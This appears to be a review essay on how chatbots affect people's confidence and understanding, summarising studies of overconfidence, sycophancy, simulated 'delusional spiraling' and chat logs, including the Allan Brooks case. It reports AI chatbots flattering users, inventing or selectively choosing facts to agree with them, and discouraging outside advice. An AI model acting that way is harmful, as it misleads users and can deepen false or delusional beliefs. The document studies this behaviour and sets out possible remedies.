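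Shiffrin and colleagues argue that illusions of understanding are unavoidable in science, with or without AI. They list nine overlapping kinds, including the belief that one knows the cause of something because a model predicts it well. Their main example is linear regression, the method of fitting a straight line to data. Many scientists use it daily but understand it less well than they think. If Shiffrin and colleagues are right, researchers would have to compare scientists who use AI with scientists who use other methods to show that AI is to blame for such illusions.

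Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, agrees that explanations are always incomplete but questions whether scientists who know this are under an illusion. He recommends formal models and preregistration (recording a hypothesis and test plan before seeing the results). Shiffrin and colleagues think mathematical models can make the illusion worse, because their precision makes an explanation look complete.

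Both effects are possible. When a model makes a definite prediction that turns out to be wrong, the people who built it learn that they had missed something. They have less opportunity to find this out if they only fit the model to data they already have. Similarly, an AI's explanation of a scientific result is more useful for exposing gaps in understanding if the scientist uses it to derive and test a new prediction. These papers rely on argument and example, and do not measure whether AI widens the gap between what scientists understand and what they think they understand.

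### When the explanation agrees with the reader

An explanation is probably most misleading when the reader already has a plausible but wrong account and the chatbot builds on it. Suppose someone thinks summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun. A sycophantic chatbot could reply that the Earth's orbit is slightly oval, that its distance from the Sun changes during the year, and that sunlight is stronger at shorter distances. All of this is true, but it doesn't explain summer. A hemisphere has summer when it tilts towards the Sun, and the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter.

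A correct explanation would conflict with a reader's mistaken belief, which might make them notice that they had not understood. An AI explanation that agrees with the belief would not prompt them to notice this. It should also be easy to follow because it uses ideas they already have, and they may take this ease as a sign that they understand.

Feeling that an explanation makes sense is not evidence that a reader was right if the chatbot fits its explanation to whatever the reader already believes. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of readers start with the right account, and that an explanation makes sense to 90% of readers when it fits their account but only 50% when it contradicts it. If the explanation is always correct, it makes sense to 90% of the readers who were right and 50% of those who were wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. The feeling then raises the probability that a reader's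 original account was right from 60% to 73%. If the chatbot always fits its explanation to the reader's account, it makes sense to 90% of both groups, and the probability stays at 60%.

The danger should be greater for mechanisms than for simple facts, since people overestimate their understanding of mechanisms more. It should also be greater when a wrong explanation fits familiar cases. The reader in the example may live in Europe and never have to explain why Australia has summer in December. People who know a little may be the most vulnerable, because those with no explanation of their own give a chatbot nothing to agree with, and experts are more likely to notice the mistake.

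There is little direct evidence for this. The experiment by Bo and colleagues, in which students fixed faulty programs, comes fairly close, because the more sycophantic chatbot left their misconceptions largely uncorrected. But it measured how strongly students believed particular statements, not how well they felt they understood the programs. Outside AI, *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes an experiment with physics videos that contained misconceptions. According to the paper, people assume that if they understand a phenomenon as they observe it, they also understand the underlying mechanism, which is another reason to expect an illusion of understanding.

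A chatbot can fit its explanation to each person's misconception. Researchers could ask people to explain the seasons, then give some of them an explanation that builds on their account and others a correct one. Everyone would rate how well they understand the seasons and then explain why Australians have summer in December. If agreement creates an illusion of understanding, people whose wrong account the chatbot had supported would rate their understanding as highly as people who had read the correct explanation, but would be much less able to explain the Australian summer.

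## Judging one's own performance when working with AI

Someone who finishes a piece of work with a chatbot's help has to decide whether it is good enough to hand in. This is harder than judging work they did alone, because the quality depends on the AI as well as on them.

### What people have to judge

Suppose a person answers 20 questions with an AI that gets 14 right. They correct two of its six mistakes but replace one of its right answers with a wrong one, so they score 14 + 2 − 1 = 15. To estimate that score, they need to know how accurate the AI is and how well they checked it, which depends on their own skill. Someone who believes the AI got 18 right will probably overestimate their score, even if they judge their own skill perfectly.

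When people work alone, they also have a reason to lower their estimate of how well they did if a problem takes a long time and the answer still looks doubtful. With an AI, a hard problem may take no more effort than an easy one. Koch (2026) points out in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that inexperience usually shows in a novice's essay, but a novice with an AI can produce one that looks like an expert's. Outside tests, people seldom find out how many of their answers were right.

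### Overestimating a score achieved with ChatGPT

In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, ChatGPT users solved an average of 12.98 of the 20 logic problems but estimated they had solved 16.50. ChatGPT averaged 13.65 on its own, so people did slightly worse than if they had accepted its answers. Judging by their own descriptions, 59% relied on it heavily without checking what it told them.

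Participants seem to have overestimated their joint score mainly because they overestimated ChatGPT, not because they took credit for its ability. On average, they thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without ChatGPT, and this estimate was the same before and after the task. They thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7, about four more than it did. The answers varied so widely that some people probably entered impossible numbers above 20, but two subgroups with much less variation gave similar averages.

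So the result depends on the model. GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT in the study, got about a third of the problems wrong. Someone who expects to get 17 right with a newer model that gets 19 right may be underestimating their score.

Participants who gave themselves higher ratings for technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies.

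### What the comparison groups show

The comparison group for the first study came from *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021), in which 3,543 people were given the same problems. For the second study, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 250 people to use ChatGPT and 250 to work alone, and promised a small bonus for accurate estimates.

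| Group | Average score | Estimated score | Overestimate | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues, no AI | 9.45 | 10.86 | 1.4 | | |
| First study, ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 | 82% | 77% |
| Second study, no AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 | 78% | 73% |
| Second study, ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 | 86% | 83% |

The historical group and the new group both worked without AI and had almost the same average score, but the new group overestimated its score by 3.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the historical group. The historical group was therefore a good guide to how many problems people can solve alone, but not to how they judge their own performance.

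It is unclear why the error was larger. Jansen and colleagues recruited people through a different website several years earlier and paid them a flat fee. The bonus in the second study does not easily explain the larger error, because if it had any effect, it should have made people's estimates more accurate.

ChatGPT users appear much more overconfident when compared with the historical group, but not when compared with the new group. In the second study, people overestimated their performance about as much without AI as with it. The average overestimates differed by only 0.1 points, and the spread of the answers suggests that the true difference is unlikely to be more than about one point in either direction. The title of Aalto University's news release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore claims more than the second study supports.

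The second study's comparison is also imperfect. Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 of the 250 people who worked alone but only five of those who used ChatGPT, mostly for finishing too quickly. This could have changed the averages of the group that worked alone.

### Whether the extra confidence is earned

In the second study, ChatGPT users had good reason, on average, to be more confident than people who worked alone, because their work was better. They scored 3.6 points higher and estimated their scores 3.5 points higher. Both groups were overconfident, but ChatGPT did not make this worse.

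Confidence ratings for individual answers look even more favourable. Averaged across right and wrong answers, confidence was about 75% without ChatGPT and 85% with it, while accuracy was 49% and 67%. People were therefore overconfident by about 27 points without ChatGPT and 18 with it.

The two measures give different results because people who worked alone were more cautious when estimating their total score than when rating each answer. Their ratings implied 15.0 right answers, but they estimated 13.6. ChatGPT users' ratings implied 17.0, almost exactly what they estimated.

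People made fewer mistakes with ChatGPT, about seven instead of ten, but were more confident in those mistakes. Their confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments with faulty AI answers. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 62% with ChatGPT and 61% without it.

These two figures may not be directly comparable, because ChatGPT users got more answers right. Rahnev (2025) examined 17 measures of metacognition and found that many depend strongly on how well people do the task.

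Calibration can get worse even as accuracy rises, if confidence rises faster. Compared with the historical group, people using ChatGPT scored 3.5 points higher, but their estimates of their own scores were 5.6 points higher. Most of that extra confidence also appeared in the newer group without AI, so ChatGPT was probably not the cause.

### Whether the weakest performers still overestimate most

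In 1999, Kruger and Dunning reported that people who did worst on a task overestimated themselves most, a pattern now known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. They suggested that people need the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one. Alternatively, people may fall back on a general belief about their ability when they are unsure how they did. If that leads them to guess near the middle, the estimate will be too high for someone who did badly and too low for someone who did well.

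Jansen and colleagues compared these explanations using a model of how often people misjudge whether an answer is right. For the logic problems, the model fitted best when this error rate fell from 50% for someone with no right answers to 35% for someone with a perfect score. A model with the same error rate for everyone fitted the data less well, so weak performers do seem to have less insight into their mistakes.

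Fernandes and colleagues used a different model to test whether the pattern remains when people work with ChatGPT:

expected share of right answers = Φ(skill)

expected estimate of that share = Φ((skill + bias) / noise)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a skill of 0 into 50% and higher skills into higher percentages. A positive bias raises everyone's estimate. Noise above 1 draws estimates towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate more than strong ones. When noise is 1, only the bias remains.

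The model estimated noise of 1.78 for the historical group and 1.01 for ChatGPT users in the first study. In the second study, the estimates were 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI. The table uses the model's central estimates of bias and noise to show what people would guess on average if their skill led to 6, 10 or 14 right answers.

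| Expected right answers | Historical group, no AI | First study, ChatGPT | Second study, no AI | Second study, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 14.2 |
| 14 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 16.9 |

In the historical group, the weakest of these three people overestimates by 2.7 points and the strongest underestimates by 0.7. With ChatGPT in the first study, all three overestimate by about three points. But in the second study the two groups are much more alike, and the weakest person overestimates most even with ChatGPT. The model's plausible range for noise in the second study's ChatGPT group is 0.93 to 1.36, so the effect may have weakened without disappearing.

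The raw results still show the familiar pattern of low scorers overestimating themselves more than high scorers. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. This is weak evidence of a real difference in insight, because the lowest group always includes some people who were unlucky. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* notes that many researchers have criticised this way of grouping people. Fernandes and colleagues' model is meant to separate such statistical effects from a real lack of insight.

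However, the scores used in the model varied little. In the first study, 136 of the 246 ChatGPT users scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. When most people submit the AI's answers, their scores are also a weaker measure of their own ability. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how they had done.

### Confidence and missing steps in event planning

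People often use chatbots for work that is harder to score than logic problems, which have one right answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party. For each event, people could request advice that GPT-4 had written in advance. The researchers had removed an important step from this advice, such as arranging transport to the campsite, and everyone who asked saw the same text.

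The advice came from an early 2024 model, so people might respond differently to the more detailed advice that current models can give. But the researchers were responsible for the missing steps, and an omission can be hard to notice no matter how good the rest of the text is.

People requested advice for 81% of the events, and those who were less confident in their own planning requested it more often. This makes it hard to tell whether later differences came from the advice or from the kind of person who asked for it. In a second study with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose who would receive advice and gave it for two of the four events. They also removed two more steps from each text.

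| Result | No advice | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| First study: share of an ideal plan's steps included | 27% | 55% |
| First study: plans that included the removed step | 30% | 15% |
| Second study: share of an ideal plan's steps included | 44% | 56% |
| Second study: share of removed steps included | 25% | 18% |

In both studies, people with advice wrote more complete plans but were less likely to include the steps the advice left out. The second study shows that the advice caused this, making people about 7 percentage points less likely to include a missing step, though people without advice also omitted three quarters of those steps. A language model scored the plans, so the exact percentages depend on how it scored them.

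Before and after planning each event, people used a seven-point scale to rate their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information. In the second study, receiving advice raised confidence in the AI by 0.24 standard deviations. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that the advice also raised people's confidence in themselves, but the results are less clear than this conclusion suggests.

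On average, people with and without advice ended up equally confident in their own planning (p = 0.999). But final confidence followed initial confidence less closely among people who received advice. A difference of one standard deviation before the task went with a difference of 0.79 afterwards without advice and 0.68 with it. Compared with people without advice, those who received it would therefore end about 0.11 higher if they began one standard deviation below average, and about 0.11 lower if they began one standard deviation above.

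The advice may have reassured people who doubted themselves and made confident people a little less sure. This is uncertain because the difference was only just significant (p = 0.042), even after the researchers enlarged the sample from 200 to 300, as they had planned, following an inconclusive first analysis. The advice had no detectable effect on people's confidence before a later event that they planned alone.

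People who copied more of the advice were more confident in their own planning afterwards. But the researchers did not control how much people copied, so people who liked the advice may have both copied more and felt more confident in the result.

It is unclear whether AI advice also makes confidence a worse guide to the quality of people's plans. Among those who requested advice in the first study, more confident people wrote less complete plans. When the researchers assigned advice at random, more confident people wrote more complete plans, and the advice did not significantly change this. The first result may reflect who asks for advice and how they use it, rather than the effect of seeing it.

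### Metacognitive decoupling

Koch argues that it is too simple to say AI strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect. He proposes the term "AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling" for a growing gap between four things: the work people produce, what they understand, how able they think they are, and how well their confidence matches their competence. Decoupling occurs when three conditions hold:

1. The work improves much more than the person's understanding.
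2. People judge their ability by the quality of the work.
3. Calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

Good evidence supports the first condition. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics with AI tutors. One group used a GPT-4 tutor without safeguards for learning. They did 48% better than other students during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A tutor designed to protect learning largely avoided this harm.

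The evidence for the second condition is mixed. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did not recognise that they did worse in a later exam without it. *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) reports that generative AI gave computer science students more confidence in their learning than one of the other two forms of support, but led to the worst quiz results of the three. In *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, Ballotti (2026) found that practising with AI harmed later performance, but did not find the overconfidence reported in earlier studies.

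Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study also distinguished their own ability from their joint score with ChatGPT. After using it, they estimated that they would have solved about five fewer problems without it. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply judge their ability by the quality of the work, although they may do so more when writing an essay than when answering multiple-choice questions.

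Koch relies heavily on the same research as evidence for the third condition. He treats its first study as showing that people's scores rose while their self-assessment got worse, but the second study's comparison group does not support this. People overestimated their total score as much with ChatGPT as without it, and they were less overconfident in individual answers when they used it. The condition is also easy to meet, because both worse calibration and unchanged calibration count as decoupling.

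Still, the proposal is useful because it separates the joint result from what a person can do alone. Researchers need to examine both to identify people who overrate their unaided ability and still account for the real improvement in the work they do with AI.

Koch acknowledges that most direct evidence comes from a few kinds of task and that many studies cover only part of his model. A fuller test would have people solve problems with or without AI, then solve similar ones alone and explain their answers. They would estimate their score on each part before learning the results. If decoupling occurs, the AI group would overestimate its unaided score by more than the other group did, even if both groups judged the first part equally well.

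Fisman and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and Perceived Competence Bias*, registered a field experiment that could show whether people overrate themselves because they used AI or because they had any help at all. It randomly assigns people to AI assistance, collaboration with another person or a control condition, and measures how competent they think they are. If people who work with a human partner overrate themselves as much as those who use AI, the problem would lie in judging shared work in general rather than in using chatbots.

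## How certainty builds over repeated exchanges

Most of the experiments described so far measured the effect of one short conversation. But people often return to the same chatbot with the same idea, a little surer of it each time. The chatbot then responds to this more confident belief, so small effects could add up.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulate this feedback loop to test whether it could make a perfectly rational person certain of something false. They call this "delusional spiraling", but their model covers only confidence in a claim, not the other symptoms of mental illness.

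### A model of the feedback loop

A user is weighing two claims, such as "vaccines are safe" and "vaccines are dangerous". The first is true. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states a view drawn from their current belief. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of rounds and says the opposite in the rest.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question, such as a study's result and a news report about side effects.
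3. With probability π, the chatbot replies sycophantically, with whatever best supports the view the user has just stated, and makes it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user applies Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

The user starts undecided, at 50%. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true claim and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false claim at any point.

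Suppose the undecided user says that vaccines seem dangerous, and the chatbot reports a severe allergic reaction. The user thinks such a report has a 3/5 chance of turning up if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so their belief in the false claim rises from 50% to 60%. If the reply was sycophantic, it only reflected what the user had said, so their belief should not have changed.

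The user is now more likely to state the false claim in the next round, and so more likely to receive support for it. Three supportive replies in a row raise their confidence in it to 77%. Once they have had 12 more replies for the claim than against it, they are over 99% sure of it.

### How often users become certain of the false claim

Very few simulated users became certain of the false claim when the chatbot was impartial, but half did when it was fully sycophantic. The other half became certain of the truth. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, significantly more users became certain of the false claim than with the impartial chatbot.

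The settings are simple enough that we can calculate how often users would ever reach 99% confidence in the false claim if conversations had no time limit. Simulations that stop after 100 rounds should give rates at or below these figures. The right-hand column is for a chatbot that chooses which facts to report but never makes any up.

| Sycophantic replies (π) | Chatbot can invent facts | Chatbot uses only true facts |
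|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 80% | 44% | 12% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

So the increase at 10% is real but small, and likely to be temporary. Even a user who was certain of the false claim would get support for it in only 46% of replies, and the rest would gradually make them less certain. But when half the replies are sycophantic, anyone more than 60% sure of the false claim hears more for it than against it, so the conversation tends to make them more certain. As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite 2025 tests that found rates of 50% to 70% in leading models of the time.

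In simulations, a chatbot that made random errors did less harm than one that made sycophantic errors. Its errors supported the false claim half the time whatever the user believed, so users who drifted towards the claim didn't get more support for it. When half the replies were random, at most 9% of users ever became certain of the false claim, compared with 31% when half were sycophantic.

Limiting the chatbot to true facts helps a lot, but it can still choose which facts to present. When a user states the false view, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 64%, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. With five facts, the chance would be 92%, and a real chatbot has far more than two to choose from, so the right-hand column probably overstates how well this safeguard works.

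False certainty was much rarer among simulated users who suspected sycophancy and tried to estimate its rate. But when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the agreement was so constant that users noticed it and stopped learning from the replies. Sycophancy was harder to detect when the chatbot carefully selected true facts, and false certainty then kept rising with the sycophancy rate.

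### Which assumptions matter

In the model, half of the users of a fully sycophantic chatbot end up certain of the truth, and a user's initial belief greatly affects the outcome. By the same calculation as in the table, a user who begins 40% sure of the false claim becomes certain of it about 26% of the time. One who begins 23% sure does so only about 3% of the time, because they mostly express doubt and the chatbot supports that too. The model therefore does not support the claim in United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed", however sceptical the user is at first.

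The model therefore explains how an open question can turn into a conviction. It explains less well how someone comes to believe something they would at first have found absurd. That would require the chatbot to introduce the idea, or the user to voice a hunch more often than they believed it.

The result depends most on two assumptions: that replies follow the user's belief, and that the user counts every reply as new evidence of fixed strength. The second assumption is doubtful for real people, who may learn little from a tenth compliment on the same idea. If a user gave each reply a likelihood ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.5, replies supporting the false claim would have to outnumber those opposing it by 49 instead of 12 for the user to reach the same certainty.

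The user also has no other source of information. If the user of a fully sycophantic chatbot also saw one weak independent fact per round, as strong as one of the chatbot's replies, the confidence level above which the evidence tends to push them further into error would rise only from 50% to 60%. By contrast, a decisive test result, 1,000 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, would cancel out about 17 supportive replies.

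Limiting the truth to two options matters less, since Batista and Griffiths reached a similar result with many possible rules. With three equally plausible answers, a fully sycophantic chatbot would leave two thirds of users, rather than half, certain of a wrong one.

Simulated users also keep asking through 100 rounds, while real users can stop earlier. Someone who leaves after three replies cannot be more than 77% sure. But people who enjoy the agreement may stay longest.

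Finally, the sycophancy rate stays the same throughout. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can become more sycophantic over repeated turns, and that this increase is sometimes larger in more capable models. Dohnány and colleagues (*Nature Mental Health*) simulated a loop in which the user and the chatbot amplify each other's beliefs. Both changes would make a spiral more likely than a fixed rate would.

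### What happens over several conversations

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people notice a bad source when they have nothing to check it against. Students discussed five science and reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and for a wrong answer every time with the others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's initial answer to that question.

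| Fifth conversation | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Student unsure, feedback after each question | 95% | 61% |
| Student sure and right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Student sure and right, feedback after each question | 67% | 21% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference to how often it persuaded people. This supports the assumption that users cannot easily tell how reliable their source is. Even with feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded most of the students who were unsure.

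Repeated contact did not make people more trusting. Without feedback, the AI was about as persuasive in later conversations as in earlier ones, because trust was high from the start. The AI argued for assigned answers instead of echoing the students, so these experiments test only part of the feedback loop.

Ibrahim and colleagues provide the main evidence on sycophancy over a longer period. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user might be making a mistake, so uncritical support could do harm.

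People's certainty about their own perspective stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version were more certain than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. The sycophantic version also did not reduce intellectual humility compared with the neutral one, or lead people to rate themselves further above average. This counts against the idea that a few weeks of agreement make people more certain in general.

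The study is a weaker test of whether a single belief can spiral. In the model, certainty builds because the user keeps asking about one claim. Participants in the study chose a topic for each conversation from a list of 16, so they did not have to return to the same question. The chatbot also kept no memory of earlier conversations.

Users did increasingly feel that the AI understood them. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. If they acted on this, they would hear fewer independent opinions. But they spent no less time with other people than users of the neutral version did, so the study does not show that this happened.

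A single conversation can also have lasting effects. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed up 47 people after about two weeks and found that changes in their moral judgments had persisted. An effect can therefore last until the next conversation, but the study does not show that a second conversation would add to it.

In experiments, agreement made people surer of a guess, a political opinion or their side of a dispute, but each experiment used only one short session. Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *JMIR Mental Health*, call for safety research to measure changes in certainty and in openness to counterevidence after people use chatbots. Until researchers measure these changes for the same belief over weeks, the evidence that certainty builds over long periods will come mostly from chat logs and individual cases.

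### What chat logs show

Severe cases make up a small share of all conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. About 0.076%, or one in 1,300, had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusional belief. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations.

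Sycophantic validation, rather than invented information, was the most common cause in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. The researchers grouped these conversations by similarity, and in most groups the problem escalated as the conversation went on. Users typically asked for confirmation and then built on it, as in the model. But the researchers had selected these conversations for signs of distortion, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary conversations escalate.

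Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who, according to themselves or their families, had been psychologically harmed by chatbot use. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched human judgments in 78% of a checked sample. More than 70% of the chatbot's messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed great importance to the user or their ideas.

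Half of these people's conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a few must have been extremely long. Conversations tended to go on longer after the chatbot had called something hugely significant or claimed to be conscious. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted them. One user repeatedly pasted a message into new conversations to bring back the chatbot's earlier personality, which kept the loop going when each conversation would otherwise have started afresh.

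Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so they cannot show that sycophancy caused the delusions. Their logs also don't measure how sure people were, only what they wrote. *AI Psychosis* (2026) also studied people's language without measuring their certainty. It found that delusion-related language can increase over long conversations, and that the increase was stronger when people were interpreting events, for example as threats, than when they were describing experiences.

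Most of the 19 people's conversations were with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. But *DelusionEval* (2026) gave more recent chatbots conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of such spirals.

### The case of Allan Brooks

The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases in which long chatbot conversations led to great confidence in outlandish beliefs. The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, is among the best documented. Fortune (2025) reports that he spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over about three weeks.

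In May 2025, Brooks asked ChatGPT a question about pi, as Milton (2026) recounts in *Man vs. Machine*. ChatGPT praised his ideas about it, and he gradually became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption banks and governments rely on. ChatGPT urged him to warn security agencies, and he did.

Brooks tried to check whether he was wrong. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT if he was deluded, and it reassured him. Four friends were enthusiastic, but they had seen only screenshots of the conversation. Most of the experts he wrote to never replied. When his brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT gave him reasons to discount the advice. Brooks called the chatbot a "hype man", so he had some idea that it was flattering him. Almost all the support he received came from ChatGPT, directly or through people who had read its replies.

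He also consulted Gemini, Google's chatbot. He first asked a leading question, and it replied that he would be a genius if the theory was viable. On May 24 he described the situation neutrally, as a hypothetical, and Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at close to zero. He spent half an hour passing each chatbot's answers to the other before he accepted this. He is now suing OpenAI.

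Brooks's case partly resembles the model, because he kept returning to a source that responded to his own beliefs, and his suspicions did not protect him. But the simulated user considers one unchanging claim, while Brooks's claims grew from a remark about pi to broken encryption and messages from aliens, with ChatGPT suggesting several of those steps.

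## Ways to bring confidence back in line with accuracy

Making people less sure of everything reduces their overconfidence, but it doesn't help them find their mistakes. To help them tell right answers from wrong ones, a remedy generally has to lower their confidence more on the wrong ones.

The table uses the example from the first section, in which a person got six of ten answers right and was 85% confident on average after a chatbot had agreed with all ten. Each remedy lowers average confidence by 25 points, but they lower confidence in individual answers by different amounts.

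| Remedy | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 79% | 25 points | 75% |
| 25 points off every answer | 64% | 54% | 0 points | 75% |
| 21 points off right answers, 31 off wrong ones | 68% | 48% | 0 points | 92% |
| 27 points off right answers, 22 off wrong ones | 62% | 57% | 0 points | 63% |

After the equal cut, the person correctly expects to have got about six right, but their answers are still in the same order of confidence. If they looked up the four they were least sure of, they would find two of their four mistakes, as many as before the cut. If the cut lowered confidence more for wrong answers, as in the third row, they would find three.

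A warning that made people doubt every decision equally would also lower confidence that is justified. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the default chatbot made people both more accurate and more confident on tasks with a right answer, so some of their added confidence was justified. Matching a model's wording to its own confidence looks more promising. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched, though this applies only to their judgments of the AI's answers, not of their own.

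### Keeping the AI's answer independent

The simplest way to get a more independent answer is to ask a neutral question without giving one's own view. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, measured how much this changes models' replies. They turned each of 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, into ten statements about the same claim, half of them denying it. Some were plain statements, while others began with "I believe", "I am convinced" or "the user believes". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to every version ten times, and two language models scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

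Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to statements had sycophancy scores 24 percentage points higher. Adding "I believe" to a plain statement clearly increased sycophancy, but changing "I believe" to "I am convinced" added little more.

Dubois and colleagues then tried to reduce sycophancy in replies to statements. The table shows their estimates, converted to changes in the odds of a higher sycophancy score compared with no remedy.

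| Remedy | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| The model had instructions to reply "without being sycophantic" | −46% |
| The model turned the statement into a question, then answered it | −62% |
| One model turned the statement into a question, and another answered it | −81% |

The last method worked best, which makes sense because the model that answered received only the question. In a separate test, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced the odds by only about 20%. People who want an independent answer are therefore better off leaving their opinion out than attributing it to someone else.

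The experiment measured only the models' replies, not whether people who read them became better calibrated. Because the questions had no agreed answers, it also can't show that the replies became more accurate. Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from the scoring, since a neutral question contains no opinion for a model to agree with.

Starting a fresh conversation removes the opinions a user has already expressed, unless the chatbot remembers them. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) had simulated users bring delusional claims to several models. A model pushed back when told to be honest or asked to assess its own replies, but it went back to affirming the claims within a few turns once the simulated user resumed. The model criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them in isolation.

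This suggests that starting a new conversation works better than demanding honesty in the old one. Luthra attributes this to models continuing in line with their earlier replies, but the experiments did not test that explanation. They also used small samples and mostly one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and again measured only outputs.

### Hearing the other side

A user can also ask for the strongest case against their view. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how a version of this affects both confidence and accuracy. Their 192 participants each answered four difficult two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer with a probability, questioned an older GPT model, and then answered again. Half of them first read model-written arguments for both answers. When asked directly,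 the GPT model answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

| Result | No arguments | Arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the model's answer, in log-odds | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score | 0.329 | 0.376 |

People who had read both sides followed the model less. They were significantly more accurate than the other group when the model was wrong, but not across all questions combined. Neither group was more accurate than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time.

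The group that read the arguments had a higher, and so worse, Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the probabilities people give and what turns out to be true. The arguments did not weaken the shift towards the model's wrong answers significantly more than the shift towards its right ones. They may therefore have worked rather like the equal cut, lowering trust in both the model's mistakes and its right answers, which were three times as common. Participants knew little about these subjects, so the result may not apply to people who already hold a firm view.

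The questions people asked the model also seem to have mattered. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's was wrong. In 40 of these, they had got the model to contradict itself or had worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Looking for information elsewhere was less reliable. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

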